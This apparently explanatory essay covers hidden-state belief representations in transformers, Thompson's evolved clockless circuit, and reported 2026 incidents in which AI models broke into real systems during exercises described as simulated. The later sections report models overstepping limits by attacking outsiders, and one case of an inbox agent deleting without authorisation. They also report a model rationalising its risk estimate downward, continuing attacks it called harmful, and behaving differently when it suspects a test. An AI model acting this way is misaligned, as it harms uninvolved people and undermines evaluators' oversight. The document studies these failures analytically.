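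The training data came from hidden Markov models, which are like POMDPs without actions or rewards. A source moves at random between hidden states and emits a symbol at each move. The network received only the symbols and learned to predict the next one. The first source had three hidden states, so each possible belief about the current state corresponds to a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one state. As symbols arrive, the correct belief jumps around the triangle, and the points it can reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

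After training, the researchers recorded the network's 64 activations for every possible input and computed the correct belief for each. They then fitted a linear map from the activations to the beliefs, and its output reproduced the fractal. It also worked on inputs they hadn't used for fitting. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the fitted map sent every input to the centre of the triangle, so the pattern did not come from the fitting method.

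For this source, however, the probabilities of the next symbol contain the same information as the belief, so a network that tracked only those probabilities would have produced the same picture. The second source emits two random bits and then a third that shows whether they differ. An observer can hold 36 possible beliefs about this source, many of which give the same prediction for the next symbol. The distances between the network's representations matched the distances between beliefs closely (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) and the distances between next-symbol predictions much less well (0.31). The beliefs were spread across the layers, so the researchers could recover them only by combining all the layers.

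A simpler source that they describe shows why a network might keep such distinctions. It repeats 0, 1, R, where R is a fresh random bit each time. After 0, 1 the next symbol is R, so 0 and 1 are equally likely. They are also equally likely after 1, 0, because that 0 may be either R or the start of a new cycle. But if the next symbol is 0 in both cases, the one after it differs. It must be 0 after 0, 1, 0 and 1 after 1, 0, 0. A network that had merged the two cases could not predict that symbol reliably. Training scores the prediction at every position, so keeping a distinction that doesn't help predict the next symbol can still reduce the error on the one after it.

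This argument is strongest for a recurrent network, which can use only its summary of the earlier symbols. A transformer can access those symbols directly and compute the distinction when it is needed. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that the theory leaves the question open for transformers, and they cite a hand-built transformer that predicts the second source perfectly without representing beliefs linearly. Their experiments show that ordinary training can preserve these distinctions, at least in small networks.

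### Larger models and more natural text

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, tested six ready-made language models on letters generated by hidden Markov models, without training them on these sources. Each language model read 20,000 letters from a source and had to infer the source's rules as well as its current state. Linear maps recovered the beliefs about the current state from the activations with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the language model and the source. For two of the four families of sources, the activations contained clearly more information about the belief than next-letter probabilities could explain.

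Balcells and colleagues also changed the activations to represent a different belief over the last ten letters. The models' predictions then moved towards those that fitted the new belief, which suggests that the models use this information rather than merely contain it. But the researchers had chosen sources that the models could predict well. They also leave open whether the part of a belief that doesn't affect the next letter influences later predictions, as the argument about 0, 1, R requires.

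Ordinary text has no known hidden state to compare with, so Jerpelea (2026) added one in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*. While one language model wrote ordinary prose, Jerpelea nudged it at each token in one of eight directions. The direction changed about every 20 tokens, always to a neighbour on a ring. A new transformer learned from the resulting text alone. A linear map could then identify the current direction from the new transformer's activations 58% of the time. Guessing would give 12.5%, and an ideal observer who knew the ring and the first model's probabilities would reach 76%.

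Most of this success did not depend on learning the ring. A second transformer, trained on text whose direction could jump to any of the other seven, reached about 52% on the same documents. Its beliefs were also less accurate, with an R² of 0.41 compared with 0.49 for the first transformer. The difference disappeared before the first change of direction in each document, where having learned the ring cannot help, so the first transformer had probably learned something about how the hidden variable moves.

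There is much less evidence from unaltered text. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched a large pretrained model for similar structures and found one supported by both prediction and intervention.

An agent with an accurate internal belief may still take the wrong action. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that models in grid worlds described in text often represented the relevant state more reliably than their behaviour showed. When an agent breaks a rule after compaction, its notes may have lost the rule, or the model may have failed to act on a rule that was still there. Both seem to have happened in the inbox test. When Wang and colleagues repeated the user's instruction after compaction, sessions with unauthorised deletions fell from 30 to 13.

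## When a left-out variable matters: an evolved circuit and a misconfigured AI test

The inbox agent's summary lost an instruction the user had written down. A description can also fail because its designers never expected the missing variable to matter. In 1996 Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex evolved an electronic circuit that depends on physical effects engineers normally leave out of descriptions of such circuits. In 2026 several AI models broke into real computer systems during exercises that their instructions had described as simulated.

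### A circuit without a clock

Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, used a field-programmable gate array. This is a chip made of small cells, and loading a new string of bits changes what each cell computes and which neighbours it takes input from. Thompson used a 10 × 10 corner of the chip's 64 × 64 cells. The task was to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding the output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

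An engineer would normally add a clock. If it ticked every microsecond, the circuit could count the ticks during each input pulse, about 500 for the low tone and 50 for the high one, and that count would be the state. Thompson allowed no clock and no components outside the chip. A signal passes through a cell in less than five billionths of a second, so the circuit had to time waves lasting up to 200,000 times as long.

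A genetic algorithm started with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. It loaded each one into the real chip, played five bursts of each tone, and scored the string by how much the average output voltage differed between the tones. It kept the best string unchanged and made the other 49 by combining and mutating strings, favouring those with high scores. The best circuit in the first generation gave a constant 5 volts whatever the input. The last stray spikes disappeared at around generation 4,100, and Thompson took the final circuit from generation 5,000, after two to three weeks. Its output switched cleanly between 5 and 0 volts with no visible delay.

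Thompson had to score the circuits by their average output voltage. His earlier attempts, which failed, checked only whether the voltage counted as a 1 or a 0 and so missed small improvements.

### Cells that lead nowhere

Engineers usually describe such a chip by its gates, its wires and the ones and zeros they carry. Under that description, a cell can affect the output only if a chain of wires leads from it to the output. About half of the cells and wires in Thompson's circuit had no such path to the output. To find out which cells mattered, Thompson had a program pick a cell at random, hold its output constant and measure the circuit again. If performance fell, the program released the cell.

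Only 32 cells were necessary, and some of these had no path to the output. One of them computed a result that no other cell used, yet holding that result constant severely degraded the circuit. Thompson suggests that these cells may have affected their neighbours through the shared power supply or electromagnetic coupling, but does not establish which.

A gate is a group of transistors that amplifies its input so strongly that its output voltage is normally at one extreme or the other. When gates feed back into each other without a clock, their voltages can spend time in between. Thompson saw this on an oscilloscope during the run, when some circuits produced waves too fast for the gates to switch fully from 0 to 1. A list of ones and zeros could not represent these voltages, so it was not a state for the circuit.

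The digital description also left out temperature. The circuit worked perfectly within about 5 °C of 31 °C, the range it had been exposed to during the search. When Thompson warmed it to 43 °C with a light bulb, the output for the high tone began to drop briefly to 0 volts. On a cool evening with the laboratory windows open, the chip cooled to 23.5 °C and the output for the low tone began to jump to 5 volts.

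The circuit's location on the chip also mattered. When Thompson loaded the same string into another corner, its score fell by about 7%. After 100 more generations there, the algorithm had found a circuit that worked perfectly. Thompson expected similar trouble on other chips of the same type, since no two have exactly the same delays and capacitances. The paper reports no test on a second chip.

Jon Bird and Paul Layzell later tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular wave. Their 2002 paper *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* reports that in one circuit the algorithm had in effect built a radio instead, which picked up a signal from nearby computers and passed it on. According to Boing Boing's *An experiment in self-evolving circuits spontaneously invented the radio* (2002), a long track on the circuit board served as the antenna. A description of the board alone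 would leave out the source of the wave. Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not have produced such a sensor. A simulated board picks up radio waves only if a programmer has included them.

### How engineers keep ones and zeros valid

Thompson notes that designing such a circuit on paper would require equations for the electrical and electromagnetic interactions of every piece of metal, oxide and silicon. Engineers avoid this by dividing a circuit into parts, limiting how the parts can affect each other, and using a clock to control when each part reads its inputs.

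Suppose a signal passes through ten cells, taking 5 nanoseconds in each, so it arrives after 50 nanoseconds. If the clock ticks every 100 nanoseconds, the voltages have settled at 0 or 1 before anything reads them. A hot chip that runs 30% slower needs 65 nanoseconds, which is still soon enough. The designer can therefore ignore temperature, the exact delay of each cell and any voltages between 0 and 1. But if the clock ticks every 60 nanoseconds instead, the hot chip will make errors that the cool one does not, and temperature becomes part of the state again.

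These restrictions use up silicon and time. Thompson thinks it reasonable to claim that the evolved circuit uses much less of the chip than a conventional design would, though a very gifted designer might prove this wrong. The engineer gives up that saving to get a circuit whose short description holds on every chip of the same type.

### Simulated or real

Between July and September 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that all four happened during exercises in which a model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

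For an agent in this position, "simulated or real" is a hidden binary variable, like the tiger's side, and the consequences of every action depend on it. Suppose that finding the data is worth 10 and that harming an outsider is worth −1,000. If p is the probability that the target is real, an attack that would succeed has an expected value of

10 − 1,000p

which is positive only if p is below 1%. When investigators replayed part of one run and asked the model, Claude Mythos 5, for this probability, it answered 5%. On these numbers the attack would be worth −40. They asked why it was going ahead, and it called the 5% "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to between 1% and 2% or less. It had received no new evidence about the target in between.

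The models had good reason to start out confident, because their instructions were explicit, but updating their beliefs on what they observed should have made them less so. For example, an agent might assign 98.9% probability to an ordinary simulation, 1% to an accidental connection to the internet, and 0.1% to a simulation that copies the whole internet. If it then observes something no ordinary simulation could produce, only the last two possibilities remain, and the probability that it is on the real internet becomes 1/1.1, or about 91%. Mythos 5 instead wrote of "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment".

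To measure this bias, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each output from the run in isolation. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly read the evidence that way after only 1% of its actions. Part of this gap is legitimate, since the copies had not seen the instructions. The trend over time is harder to justify. Investigators paused the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The share of answers that said they might peaked at about 88% early on and later fell to nearly zero, while evidence of a real system kept arriving. After the second context compaction, the share jumped to about 40%, so the answer also depended on how the model's notes happened to summarise its past.

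Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether its surroundings were real. Another model, which Anthropic uses internally, tested this at length and concluded that it was inside a replica. Much later it recognised the name of a real company and stopped attacking it. But when investigators replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

A third model, Claude Opus 4.7, correctly recognised that its target was a real company but attacked anyway, because it assumed that any company it could reach with the fictional target's name was part of the exercise. The agent needed to know whether it had permission as well as whether the target was real. Clues that it lacked permission made it much less likely to go ahead.

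### When a better estimate doesn't change the action

Evidence should change an agent's behaviour if the agent cares about what the evidence reveals. If an attack gives a reward of 10 whether the target is simulated or real, its expected reward is 10 whatever the agent believes, so evidence about whether the target is real can't change the agent's choice. For this agent, the distinction is as irrelevant as the walker's side was under the x² penalty. The people whose systems it attacks would use a different reward, under which the distinction matters.

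A separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, let researchers examine this more directly. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it targeted a software project maintainer who had nothing to do with the test.

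In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (October 2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed that run in a simulation. They took the summary the agent would have been working from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation. The table shows their results alongside those from Anthropic's similar experiments on its own incident.

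| What the researchers added | What Mythos 5 said | What Mythos 5 did |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: signs that the system was real | The share of replays in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88% | Acted outside the exercise about 45% of the time, as before |
| Anthropic: a line stating outright that the system was on the public internet | Not measured separately | Never continued by the original route, though 22% of replays looked for a simulated one |
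| Järviniemi and colleagues: up to 16 edits about the maintainer | After about four edits, usually said that an attack would be harmful and out of scope | Continued the attack in every replay |
| Järviniemi and colleagues: all 16 edits and an instruction not to attack | Not measured separately | Continued in 3 of 25 replays |

In AISI's scenario, telling the model that the target was real didn't lower the attack rate, but telling it not to attack lowered the rate a great deal. An outright statement that the target was real did work in Anthropic's scenario, so the fact affected the model's behaviour in at least one setting. The model may also answer a direct question using a different judgement from the one that guides its next action. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured completing the task, but they call their evidence for this indirect. Whatever the cause, a more accurate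 estimate of the state was not enough to correct the agent's goal.

Newer models did better, but it is hard to tell why. In a broader test with 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 took an attack on an outsider to its final stage in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Claude Opus 5 and none for Claude Opus 5.5. The newer Claude models were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment (whether they behave as intended) was being tested. The researchers therefore also faced a hidden variable, which was whether the model suspected a test. If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, its test results will not predict its behaviour elsewhere.

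### Signs that a variable is missing

One sign of a left-out variable is that the past still helps with prediction even when the described state is known. A chip that has been running for an hour is warmer than one just switched on, so Thompson's circuit could respond differently to the same tone with the same settings. Mythos 5 showed a similar dependence. When investigators inserted a reminder of which systems it was allowed to touch, it stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next action, and 40% of the time if three turns had passed. The rule was the same in both cases, so predicting what the agent would do also required knowing how long ago it had read the rule.

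Failure after a transfer is another sign that a description leaves out a variable that matters. Thompson's circuit got worse in a different corner of the same chip, and the evolved radio would have stopped producing its wave if someone had moved the computers away. Each depended on something that stayed constant during development, so nobody could notice it until it changed. Success under constant conditions is therefore weak evidence that a description is complete. Thompson planned to test future circuits on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that the search could not come to depend on one particular chip, temperature or voltage.

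The clearest sign of a left-out variable is an outcome that should be impossible under the model. For example, a cell that leads nowhere in a diagram of gates and wires shouldn't be able to change the output, and an outside company's server shouldn't be able to reply during an exercise without internet access. A belief update cannot repair such a model, because a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. An agent that has ruled out "real" will spread its belief over the remaining simulations, however far-fetched, until it adds the missing possibility to S.

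### Whether a finer state is safer

With unlimited data and computing power, adding a correct variable never makes the best plan worse, but designers have to know which variable to add. Recording the ones and zeros in Thompson's chip a thousand times more often would not have revealed the temperature, and a detailed model of the oscillator's components would not have included the computers nearby. Jaynes's physicist could not have listed the kind of argon before the discovery of whifnium.

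Variables also differ greatly in how much complexity they add. Adding "simulated or real" to an agent's state only doubles the number of states, which is worthwhile when a mistake can harm strangers. Adding the voltage at every point in a chip would make the design impossible. A designer can reasonably accept some extra states to guard against a serious mistake and leave out details whose worst effect is small.

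The other option is to make the short description true, as engineers do with a clock. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. An agent in a properly isolated exercise can treat everything it reaches as simulated. But isolation can fail, as it did here, so the agent still needs a way to respond when its surroundings don't fit the description.

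That may require a new action rather than a new variable. The internal research model began exploring the internet after its assigned target shut down. In replays, investigators gave it a command for ending the task if its environment had failed, and told it that justified use would not be penalised. In replays that started when it discovered the target was gone, it ended the task within four turns every time.
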